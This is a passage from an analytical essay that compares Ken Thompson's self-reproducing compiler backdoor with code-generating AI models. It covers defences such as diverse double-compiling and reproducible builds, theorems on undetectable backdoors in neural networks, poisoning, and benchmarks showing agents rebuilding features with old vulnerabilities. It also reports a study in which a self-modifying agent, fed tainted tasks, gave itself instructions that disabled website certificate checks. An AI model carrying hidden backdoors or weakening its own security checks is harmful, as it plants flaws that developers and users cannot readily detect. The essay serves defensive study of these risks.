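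The clean compiler's binary was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. Cox installed the altered binary and then rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from untouched source. The new compiler was again 12,918 bytes, and Thompson's password let him log in as the administrator. He also made a similar change to the modern Go compiler. That compiler then altered the message printed by a test program, and it kept doing so after he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler.

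The files show that Thompson finished the code by June 1975. He let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the compiler without telling them what was in it. They noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, because a bug in Thompson's code added one byte per round. They experimented with it until the self-copying broke, but Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what they had found. Several accounts say the group noticed nothing, including the dissertation in which the security researcher David A. Wheeler set out the main defence. Wheeler has since corrected this, quoting Thompson's own account from 2021 (*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*).

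### What the attack proves

Thompson's demonstration shows that clean source code does not guarantee a clean binary. He notes that tools besides the compiler could also insert a backdoor if they handle programs, such as assemblers, loaders and the processor's microcode.

Thompson drew a broader moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His demonstration shows only that reading the source is not a sufficient check, and it leaves open whether some other check would work. A binary with the backdoor differs from one without it, by 2,194 bytes in Cox's experiment, but a user in 1984 had no clean binary to compare it with.

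The lecture also doesn't show that such attacks are common. Cox thinks nobody needs Thompson's method when there are much easier ways to attack a supply chain, and the LiteLLM attack, which required only a stolen credential, is consistent with his view. The backdoor is also fragile, because it has to recognise particular lines of the compiler's source, which developers may rewrite at any time. But it would be unwise to rely on this fragility. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a careful attacker can prepare for such changes, and that a compiler that misbehaves because of a broken backdoor may just seem to have an ordinary bug.

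### Diverse double-compiling

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a defence in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions, gave a formal proof and tested it on real compilers. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) gives a clear, short version. Let S be the source of the suspect compiler, A its binary, and T a second, independently developed compiler.

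1. Compile S with A to get a binary X.
2. Compile S with T to get a binary Y.
3. Compile S with X to get a binary V.
4. Compile S with Y to get a binary W.
5. Compare V and W bit for bit.

Many readers of Schneier's post objected that two different compilers never produce identical binaries. That is true of X and Y, but the method doesn't compare them. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers turn a small program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. Similarly, X and Y contain different instructions but are both working versions of the compiler described by S, so they should produce the same output from the same input. In steps 3 and 4, that output is a compiler.

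| Binary | Compiler that makes it from S | If A is honest | If A has Thompson's backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | Clean | Backdoored |
| Y | T | Clean | Clean |
| V | X | Clean | Backdoored |
| W | Y | Clean, identical to V | Clean, different from V |

This version misses the case where an attacker has altered A so that it adds a backdoor to `login` but does not copy the alteration into new compilers. X is then clean, and V and W match, even though A is compromised. Wheeler's own procedure catches this because it compares W with A itself. This comparison works directly if the supplier made A by having the compiler compile its own source. If the supplier used an older version to make A, the tester first compiles the older version's source with T, then uses the result to compile S.

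The test assumes, among other things, that compilation is deterministic, meaning that the compiler described by S always gives the same output for the same input. Some compilers make random choices while optimising, so the tester has to set their random seed in advance. Many tools also write the current time into their output, which makes every result different. T doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as the compiler it produces works correctly.

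S must also be the source the supplier used to make A, and the test must compile it with the same options and libraries. This can be hard to arrange. Wheeler and a colleague tried to reproduce the copy of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that came with the Fedora distribution of Linux, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the supplier's build before starting the test. If that doesn't reproduce A, a later mismatch isn't evidence of a backdoor.

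Finally, T has to compile S correctly, and neither T nor the computer running the test may contain a backdoor that affects the result in the same way as the one in A.

Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, but the test only requires trusting what T does with this one piece of source code. T could be full of backdoors aimed at other programs and still give a valid result. If T contains a backdoor that affects the result and differs from A's, the binaries won't match, and the tester will investigate. T can also be extremely slow, produce slow programs or lack most of the features people want, so a tester could write a small compiler for the purpose. To pass the test, an attacker has to compromise A and T in matching ways, but the tester can choose T after the attack or repeat the test with several choices of T.

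Diverse double-compiling uses compilers A and T to check each other. One clean compiler is enough to expose a backdoor in the other, and the tester doesn't need to know in advance which one is clean. If testers dropped A and used T for everything, everyone would have to trust T, with nothing to check it.

### How the test has worked in practice

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler that he had good reason to believe was clean. The binaries didn't match, and after a long search he found two causes, neither malicious. A bug made tcc mishandle certain 8-bit numbers, so it generated slightly longer instructions than necessary when compiling itself. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without clearing the last two bytes, which kept whatever data was already there. Once he worked around both problems, the results were identical.

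He then tested two small Lisp compilers, one of which another researcher had deliberately given a self-copying backdoor. The compiler without the backdoor passed and the other failed. He compared the binaries and found a pattern for recognising a login program, which no compiler has a legitimate reason to contain.

Wheeler's realistic test case was GCC. He used Intel's C compiler as T because a separate company had written it and could not legally have borrowed much of GCC's code. Intel's compiler couldn't compile several newer versions of GCC, so he had to go back to version 3.0.4, but the test succeeded. It covered only GCC's C compiler, not the assembler, the linker (which joins separately compiled pieces into one program) or the operating system, although the same method could be extended to them.

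A match is therefore strong evidence, while a mismatch only shows that something needs explaining. Even after a match, someone still has to read the compiler's source, because a backdoor written openly in S would appear in both V and W, as would any unwelcome feature the supplier added on purpose. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. His test would not normally have flagged this. The test takes the compiler's binary out of the trusted base but leaves in its source, which developers know how to review.

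### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler, while reproducible builds let users check whether the other binaries they download match their published source. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) quotes a definition by which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Several people can then rebuild a program on their own machines and compare hashes with the supplier's copy. If the supplier's build server has added something, the hash of its copy will differ from theirs.

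The LiteLLM packages of March 2026 would have failed such a check, because the malicious code was not in the public repository. However, rebuilding XZ from its official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive contained the script that activated it. Only a comparison between the archive and the project's repository would have shown the difference.

The same source code can produce different binaries because build tools record incidental facts about each build. Levsen, who has worked on the problem since 2014, lists timestamps as the leading cause of failure, followed by the names of the folders where the build took place. Debian, a major Linux distribution, has fixed thousands of such problems. In May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in its forthcoming release, forky. The figure was 95.6% for trixie, the current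 stable release, and 82.7% for trixie's security updates, although that set is small and only 15 source packages caused the failures.

Debian's release team now blocks most new packages that aren't reproducible, as well as packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. It still allows older packages that were never reproducible. In an example from Levsen, 60 of the 2,268 packages installed on one machine did not match. Nearly all of those differences are probably harmless, but nobody can be sure without inspecting them, and an attacker could hide a malicious change among them.

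The rebuilds also help only if somebody uses the results. In its June 2026 report, the Reproducible Builds project (2026) describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a tool that lets Debian users install only reproducible packages. Users who rely on such a tool and don't rebuild packages themselves trust that the people running the rebuilding servers aren't all compromised or colluding. Levsen asks his audience whether they really want to put all their trust in him, and encourages others to run rebuilding servers, of which Debian had five or six when he spoke.

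A reproducible build does not by itself detect Thompson's backdoor, because the definition requires the same build environment, including the compiler. If Debian's compiler had a hidden backdoor, every independent rebuilder would use that compiler, get the same compromised program and report a match. Diverse double-compiling still needs reproducibility, because a bit-for-bit comparison is useless if the output changes on every run.

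### Starting from a program small enough to read

Another way to deal with an untrusted line of binaries is to start a new one, which the Go developers do in part. Anyone can use Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, to compile Go 1.5, then use Go 1.5 to compile Go 1.6, and so on to the present version. Cox argues that because no version has to compile itself, the chain has no place for a backdoor that exists only in a binary. Users must still trust the C compiler that builds Go 1.4.

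Bootstrapping projects try to remove that too. They start with a seed, a binary small enough for a person to check every instruction by hand, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. That tool builds the next, and so on up to a full compiler. The software distribution GNU Guix has gone furthest. In 2023 its developers announced a 357-byte seed. The seed does little more than turn typed digits into machine instructions, but Guix uses it to build a simple assembler, then a basic C compiler, then a program called GNU Mes, and eventually GCC and everything that GCC compiles.

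GNU Mes combines a small C compiler with an interpreter for the language Scheme. Its developers tested it with diverse double-compiling, using three major versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and later tcc, and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of the method on a binary, apart from his own work. He welcomes it but notes that the three distributions share many components and that three versions of GCC are not very diverse.

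Users have to trust more than the 357-byte seed. Somebody has to read the source code of every stage, some of which is written in a very primitive notation. The steps also run on an existing Linux kernel, under a ready-made interpreter that directs the builds, and either could interfere. Wheeler's page lists a January 2026 work by Laurent Huberdeau that starts from the Unix shell instead. The shell is a much larger program than Guix's seed, but it exists in several independent versions, so a tester can repeat the process with each one and compare the results.

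All of these methods also assume that the processor hasn't been tampered with. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle extend to hardware, but testing whether two chips are equal is far harder than comparing two files. Chip designers often can't see the full design of their own chips, because the companies that license parts of it to them don't allow it.

### Three real attacks

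The best-known attacks through development tools were all simpler than Thompson's. The Induc virus, which researchers discovered in 2009, infected installations of Delphi, a compiler for a language based on Pascal. Every program that an infected installation then compiled contained the virus. Induc spread differently from Thompson's backdoor, although an NYU page of notes on his lecture calls it "the same attack". It altered a library file that Delphi includes in the programs it builds, and it reached a new developer when an infected program ran on their computer. It didn't depend on Delphi compiling itself, and a fresh installation removed it until another infected program ran. A test that checked only the compiler's own binary would have missed it, which is why Wheeler includes the libraries in what the tester has to rebuild.

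XcodeGhost was a 2015 counterfeit of Xcode, the software that developers use to build apps for Apple devices. Attackers persuaded developers to download it from unofficial sites, and it added malicious code to their apps even though their source code was clean. The security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps, including versions of WeChat and Angry Birds 2. Many of the infected apps passed Apple's review and entered the App Store. Developers could have avoided the problem by downloading Xcode from Apple or checking the signature on their copy.

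The SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, changed source code during a build and left the compiler unaltered. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Malware on the company's build server waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced a source file with a version containing a backdoor, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, which it estimates fewer than 18,000 customers installed. Wheeler recommends independently checked reproducible builds against this kind of attack. The check requires a second build on a machine the attacker doesn't control, and since Orion's source isn't public, only SolarWinds or someone it had given the source to could have done one.

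Compilers that copy their own backdoors into new versions of themselves, as Thompson described, have rarely appeared outside demonstrations. Wheeler's page includes programmer Mike Stute's story about a former graduate student who had altered a university's compiler so that it reinfected itself and put a secret password into the login program. The story is one person's recollection, and Stute says he worked for 15 days before suspecting the compiler.

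## Where a code-generating model resembles a compromised compiler, and where it does not

A coding model also produces programs, and almost nobody can inspect how it works. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) compares the model with Thompson's compiler and concludes that the model is harder to check. The comparison doesn't require the model to be strictly a compiler. Thompson said that any program that handles other programs could carry his attack, and *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a complete version that uses a utility that runs after the compiler.

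### Matching the parts

| Thompson's attack | Regenerated code | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler binary | The model's weights | Experts can trace what a binary's instructions do |
| Compiler source | Training data and training code | The data don't spell out the behaviour |
| The `login` program | The regenerated library | Many different outputs would be acceptable |
| The compiler compiling itself | Training a new model on an older one's output | The copying is inexact |

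The weights and the binary are the closest match, since people use both without reading them. But each instruction in a binary does one defined thing. A backdoor like Thompson's has to compare its input with a pattern and then jump to different code, and McDanel points out that a patient analyst can find those instructions. In a model, the same behaviour could depend on small contributions from many weights. McDanel suggests that this behaviour might appear only when the prompt contains a particular copyright header or author's name, though he does not claim to have observed this.

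Training data are a poor substitute for source code. A reviewer can read a compiler's source to learn what the compiler should do, but even someone who read all of a model's training examples couldn't predict what the model would write. Training data can help defenders, though, by preserving evidence of an attack. Thompson deleted his alterations from the compiler's source, whereas someone who poisons a public web page can't delete the copy that an AI company has already collected. If the company keeps its data, the poisoned text is still there, among a vast amount of other text.

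`login` and the library differ in how fully their correct behaviour is specified. The source of `login` and the rules of C determine how the compiled program should behave, and accepting Thompson's password plainly violates them. A request for a function that reads dates specifies far less, and thousands of different programs would satisfy it. Extra behaviour in one of them may be a backdoor, a mistake or a harmless choice. The difference is smaller when the model rewrites an existing library, because the developer can compare the new code with the original.

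The resemblance is weakest for self-compilation. Thompson's compiler contained code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted an exact copy of the backdoor. Training a new model on an older model's output involves no such mechanism, so a flaw may carry over, fade or change. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) nevertheless describes compromises passing through successive training phases as Thompson's attack "all over again". The warning is reasonable, but the essay treats this transmission as certain when it depends on how each phase works.

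A closer counterpart is an agent that rewrites its own harness. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies three research agents that test themselves on a set of coding tasks, then modify their own tools and instructions, but not the model's weights, to do better. The researchers supplied tainted tasks and checked whether later versions wrote insecure code when given ordinary work. One agent, Hyperagents, did so when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave itself instructions that often led it to turn off the check that a website is genuine. The contamination often persisted through later rounds with clean tasks.

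The attack failed on another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which an attacker in their scenario could not have done. The original prompt was for general improvements to the agent, but the attack needed improvements specific to the tainted tasks. Several other kinds of vulnerability did not get past preliminary trials. Thompson could be sure that his backdoor would copy itself, but Roesner and Kohno found that success depended on the agent's design and its underlying model, neither of which the attacker controls.

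### What carries over

Although the comparison is weak in these respects, Thompson's main lesson still applies. A tool that writes programs can add things its user never requested. A developer can give a model a clean library, trustworthy tests and a careful prompt and still receive code with a backdoor, so the code needs checking even when the inputs have been checked.

A compromised model would also reach everyone who uses it, as a compromised compiler does. A scanner can search for a poisoned package by name, but flaws from a compromised model would be in private repositories, under whatever function names each project used, and no list of components would connect them.

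### Code that people can read

In his lecture, Thompson said that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. This was true of his own backdoor, because the compiler added it after anyone could have read the source. A model writes the source itself, which a compiler then translates like any other. Any flaw the model introduces is therefore in the text, and a reader sees the same text that the compiler receives. Invisible characters can make code display misleadingly, but common tools warn about them.

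*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, the tool that turns machine instructions into a readable form, to hide the attack. A model can't alter a developer's text editor in this way once it has finished writing code. An agent with permission to install software might be able to, which is a good reason to review its code on a machine that the agent can't change.

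Readable output is the best answer to Thompson's argument. When a competent person reads a piece of regenerated code and understands all of it, the model leaves the trusted base for that piece, whatever is in its weights. But this only works for as much code as people can read. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need half an hour for Karpathy's 150-line file, a 40-hour working week for 12,000 lines of small replacements, and about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks, for GitHub's 800,000-line runtime.

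Reviewing a random sample of the code is much better for finding accidental flaws than planted ones. If 5% of a project's functions contain a mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 of them at random should find about five and learn that the code is unreliable. If the project instead contains a single planted flaw, a reviewer who reads a random tenth of the functions has only a 10% chance of seeing the one that contains it. Automated scanners can check all the code, but they mostly look for known kinds of flaw.

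A reader may also see a planted flaw and not find it suspicious. In Python, the insecure web request that Roesner and Kohno studied differs from the secure one by a couple of lines, and programmers sometimes write those lines for good reasons, such as reaching an internal server. McDanel notes that people could dismiss a planted vulnerability as a hallucination or as poor code. If the reviewer fixes the line, this mistake does little harm to the program, but it hides evidence that the model is compromised. There is no innocent reason for a compiler to contain a pattern for recognising a login program, so finding one is strong evidence of tampering. Models make so many ordinary mistakes that one more doesn't prove tampering, and reviewers could catch several planted flaws without suspecting the model.

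### Why the test for compilers does not transfer

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler's binary by building its source with a second compiler. Most of the assumptions behind this check fail for a large model.

The tester needs the source, which for a model would mean the full training data, the training code and every setting. The companies behind the leading models don't publish these, but some research groups do publish all of this for smaller models.

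The second compiler must give the source the same meaning as the first. C has a written standard that defines what most programs should do, but no standard defines which weights a collection of text should produce. The nearest thing to a second compiler is a separate set of training software and chips. If the two sets round numbers slightly differently, they will produce different weights, with nothing to show that either is wrong.

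Compilation must also be deterministic. A large training run may not be, because it spreads its additions over thousands of chips and their order can vary from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total, and later steps can magnify the difference. Engineers can force a fixed order if they accept somewhat slower training, so the requirement can be met in principle even where it isn't in practice. An outsider who wanted to repeat the run exactly would probably still need the same kind of hardware and enough money to train the whole model again.

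The final bit-for-bit comparison is useless without a reason to expect identical files. A tester could compare how two models behave instead, but a backdoor usually appears only when its trigger is present, and the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Even if all these assumptions held, the method would lack its second round, in which the two newly built compilers compile the source again and produce identical files. A newly trained model can't turn its own training data into another model, because the training software does that. So no later step would remove the harmless differences between two training runs.

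Developers can bootstrap a compiler from a tiny trusted seed because each tool in the chain builds the next. A code-generating model has no such trusted starting point, because a tiny model that somebody fully understood would not build a larger one in that way. The training software is made of ordinary programs, though, so developers can apply reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling to it.

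An exact rebuild of a model would also prove less than an exact rebuild of a compiler. After Wheeler's test, a compiler's source still needs review, but people can read it. If a model's training data were poisoned, an exact rebuild would reproduce the poison's effects and still match the original, and nobody could review the data by reading it.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, outsiders who can't rebuild the model can't rely on examining its weights instead. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing trivial details of the application, such as the last digits of the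 amount.

A backdoor in their sense has a secret key that lets anyone who holds it change any input slightly and get the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As in most of cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

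| | The inspector can only try inputs | The inspector sees all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Problem assumed to be hard | Reversing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to undo | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices), or finding a tightly linked group hidden in a random network |
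| Can someone who sees altered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

The first result uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, so testing will not expose it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights, so such a person might notice it.

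The second result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. One of the two kinds of network uses a method called random Fourier features, and computes its answer as

sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

where x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then leaves them alone, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows the right procedure, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. They look random to everyone else, but someone with the key can shift the input so that every cosine changes sign. The sum then changes sign too, and the answer flips. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honest ones would mean solving the lattice problem.

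This affects attempts to verify training as well as to inspect weights. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed code on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless somebody also certified the random numbers used in training. A bit-for-bit rebuild using the trainer's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

The second result is far removed from a coding model. Most networks start from random numbers but then adjust them at length during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

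Later work has extended the guarantee to more kinds of network. Bogdanov and colleagues cover some deep networks, provided the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect it, up to a small margin of error. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered already-trained image classifiers. On one standard set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. Their proof shows that the altered classifier is hard to tell apart from a clean one with added random noise. It does not show that the altered file looks like the original.

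*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but it assumes that developers scramble every model, including those without backdoors, with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

This means that inspecting a model and finding no backdoor doesn't prove it has none. To prove that, an inspector would need some reason why the known constructions, and others like them, can't apply to that model. These results don't show that any deployed model has a backdoor, or that anyone could hide one with the same guarantee in a model that writes code.

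The theorem is about a dishonest trainer. Outsiders who can only add poisoned examples to the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for a common type of poisoning, in which the model can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers only from the answers attached to the examples. If training on those examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

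However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is a separate and possibly harder problem. The result will mostly help a company that has already caught an attack and wants to know what else would trigger it.

### McDanel's proposal to compare models

McDanel accepts that inspecting weights isn't feasible at present and suggests using several models to check each other. Each model writes its own answer to the same request. Every other model then scores that answer by how predictable it finds the text. For an answer c made of the tokens (words or fragments of code) w₁ to wₙ, model M gives the score

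L(c, M) = (1/n) · Σ log P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁, M)

which is the average log-probability of each token given the ones before it. The system keeps the answer that the other models find most predictable on average. If one model has planted something strange, the others should give it a low score.

The paper reports no experiment, and McDanel says the idea depends on two assumptions. One is that the planted change is large compared with the whole answer. Suppose the change is five tokens long, and the other models give each of those tokens a log-probability of −8 where an ordinary token would get −0.5. This lowers the average log-probability by 0.75 in a 50-token answer but by less than 0.04 in a 1,000-token answer, where ordinary differences in style could easily hide it. The calculation also favors detection by assuming that the other models give insecure code a low probability. Programmers have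 turned off certificate checks in a great deal of public code, so a model trained on that code may give the insecure line a fairly high probability.

The other assumption is that the models' origins differ enough that they don't share hidden flaws. The evidence on ordinary mistakes is discouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. With programs from a single model, the share was less than 30%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HELM, a collection of benchmark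 tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed even more often, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same thing but are more optimistic. They repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of student programmers, running 48 versions of a program that decides whether to authorise a missile launch on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. They traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures after voting.

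These experiments measured accidental errors, whereas McDanel is mainly worried about deliberate ones. Wheeler faced the same objection, because the 1986 experiment seemed to undermine any method that relies on two independent programs. He replied that two compilers might well share an accidental bug but are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident. McDanel could say something similar about a backdoor planted in one company's model, but his reply would be weaker because companies train their models on much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned pages could affect several models.

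The bigger difficulty is that two clean models will almost never write identical code. In Wheeler's test, two clean compilers should produce identical files, so any difference calls for an explanation. A difference between two models' code is only weak evidence that either is compromised. McDanel's method can only pick the most conventional answer, which may often be a good choice but could also mean rejecting a correct, unusual fix in favour of a common mistake.

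### Yona's argument for interpretability

Itay Yona's *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* instead uses Thompson's lecture to argue for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's weights compute. His premise is that neural networks execute code, even though they look like tables of numbers. He compares them with the output of movfuscator, a tool that rewrites any program using only one type of machine instruction. The rewritten program looks nothing like the original but runs the same algorithm. Weights can likewise implement almost any function, including one that treats a few specially made inputs differently, and nobody has written or read the code they implement.

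Yona concludes that anyone who can change the weights can plant a backdoor, even if researchers have solved the problem of giving AI systems good aims. The risk will last until people can fully reverse-engineer networks. He thinks defenders still have one advantage over Thompson's victims, because for the foreseeable future an AI system won't be able to hide its weights from the people examining them.

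Yona is right that a model's good behaviour doesn't protect it from someone who can edit it. But the 2022 theorem he cites in support also counts against his remedy, interpretability. For the networks in the theorem's second result, no efficient method of examining the weights, including any feasible form of interpretability, will find the backdoor. Interpretability might still work well on the models people actually use, which the theorem doesn't cover, but that wouldn't provide the guarantee he seems to want.

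Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for certain tasks a user can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and writing a replacement library has no obvious structure of that kind. It is simpler for a developer who regenerates a library to check the code and ignore the weights.

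Interpretability also requires access to the weights. Most developers use the leading models through a company's service, so only the company, or someone it chooses to admit, can inspect them. An honest company could use interpretability to search for poison that outsiders had put in its training data. Its customers would still have to trust its report of the result, and they couldn't use the method to check whether the company itself had planted something.

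## How often agents write vulnerable code when they rebuild existing features

A model can write vulnerable code even if nobody has tampered with it. Researchers have measured how often this happens by having agents rebuild features of real programs, which is close to replacing a library. On tasks where human programmers once made a security mistake, the best agents tested by September 2026 wrote working code more than 80% of the time but avoided the old mistake in fewer than 40% of tasks. Agents do much better on easier tasks, so the measured rates depend heavily on which tasks are chosen.

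### Functional tests and security tests

A functional test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a login function, tests might check that the right password lets a user in and that a wrong one doesn't. A security test imitates an attack and checks that the attack fails. Some researchers instead use a scanner, which looks for known kinds of flaws without running the code.

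The functional pass rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes the functional tests. The secure pass rate is the share on which the code also passes the security tests. Code that doesn't work doesn't count toward the secure pass rate, because a function that does nothing is hard to attack but useless.

Security tests check only for known flaws. Code that passes them may contain other flaws, so the secure pass rate is an upper bound on how often an agent writes secure code. The bound can fail if a test rejects secure code for an irrelevant reason, such as an unexpected function name, but benchmark designers try to remove such tests.

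### Rebuilding features that once had a flaw

The most relevant benchmark is SusVibes, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and built from the histories of open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the model's code with little review. In each of the benchmark's 186 tasks, an agent has to add a feature that the project's developers first wrote with a vulnerability, which they later fixed.

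1. They collected more than 20,000 changes that had fixed vulnerabilities, then kept those in fairly modern Python projects where the developers had also changed the tests.
2. They went back to the version just before each fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the flaw.
4. A third agent checked that the request covered every line of the fixed feature. If it didn't, they deleted more code and wrote a new request.
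5. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything.

People then read all the security tests and rewrote any that required one particular implementation. On average, a project has 236,000 lines of code and a fixed feature has 175. Each task averages about 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, which cover only the flaw that the developers fixed.

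Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness produced working code most often, on 57.0% of tasks. Its code both worked and passed the security tests on 11.8% of tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Secure pass rates across the 12 combinations of model and harness ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

One task was to rebuild the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The fixed version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could use the timing difference to work out which usernames exist. The function still returned the right result every time, so it passed the functional tests.

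The agents had already received a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet first pick the likely kinds of flaw from a list, its secure pass rate rose to 14.5%, but its functional pass rate fell to 50.0%. Telling it exactly which kind of flaw to avoid helped only slightly, with a secure pass rate of 15.1% and a functional pass rate of 55.4%.

The agents in SusVibes see the rest of the project but not the deleted feature, so their task is closest to writing a replacement from a specification alone. A developer who gives the agent the library's current source also gives it the security fixes in that source. This should help the agent avoid vulnerabilities, but SusVibes doesn't measure by how much.

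### Newer models on the same tasks

In 2026 Ilya Kabanov, who runs the research company The Weather Report, repeated the test on a 200-task version of SusVibes. He ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in their developers' own harnesses. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports functional pass rates of 83–95% and secure pass rates of 24–36%.

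Checkmarx, which sells software that finds vulnerabilities, commissioned the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Kabanov's company controlled the choice of tests and models, the analysis and the conclusions. But Checkmarx wrote its own account of the results, in which it describes AI output as getting less safe. More requests now produce working code with the old flaw, because far more requests produce working code. However, working code is more likely to be secure than it was with Claude 4 Sonnet.

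Checkmarx also says that 65–75% of working patches contained the old flaw. This can't be right for the best model if its secure pass rate was 36% of all tasks. At most 95% of its patches worked, so at least 38% of the working ones were secure and at most 62% contained the flaw.

Kabanov tried several ways to improve the results. A one-line reminder to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points. In a small check, the highest reasoning setting didn't improve security and halved the number of working patches. The secure pass rate rose to 43–49% when the agent first wrote a threat model, which lists ways someone might attack the feature and how to prevent them. Adding a security review after coding raised the rate to 47–56%. Checkmarx says the threat model doubled the cost of writing the code and that adding the review brought it to about 2.5 times the original. Lagonsin (2026),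 in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, says four to five times.

In some of the failures Kabanov examined, the agent had named the correct defence in its threat model but then wrote code without it, so a lack of information did not cause these failures.

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, has tested newer models for its public leaderboard, which is based on SusVibes. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the highest secure pass rate, 37.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 34.1% for OpenAI's model. The second post lists Fable 5.1 at 36.9%, which is one task fewer out of about 179.

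| Model and harness | Works | Works and passes security tests | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
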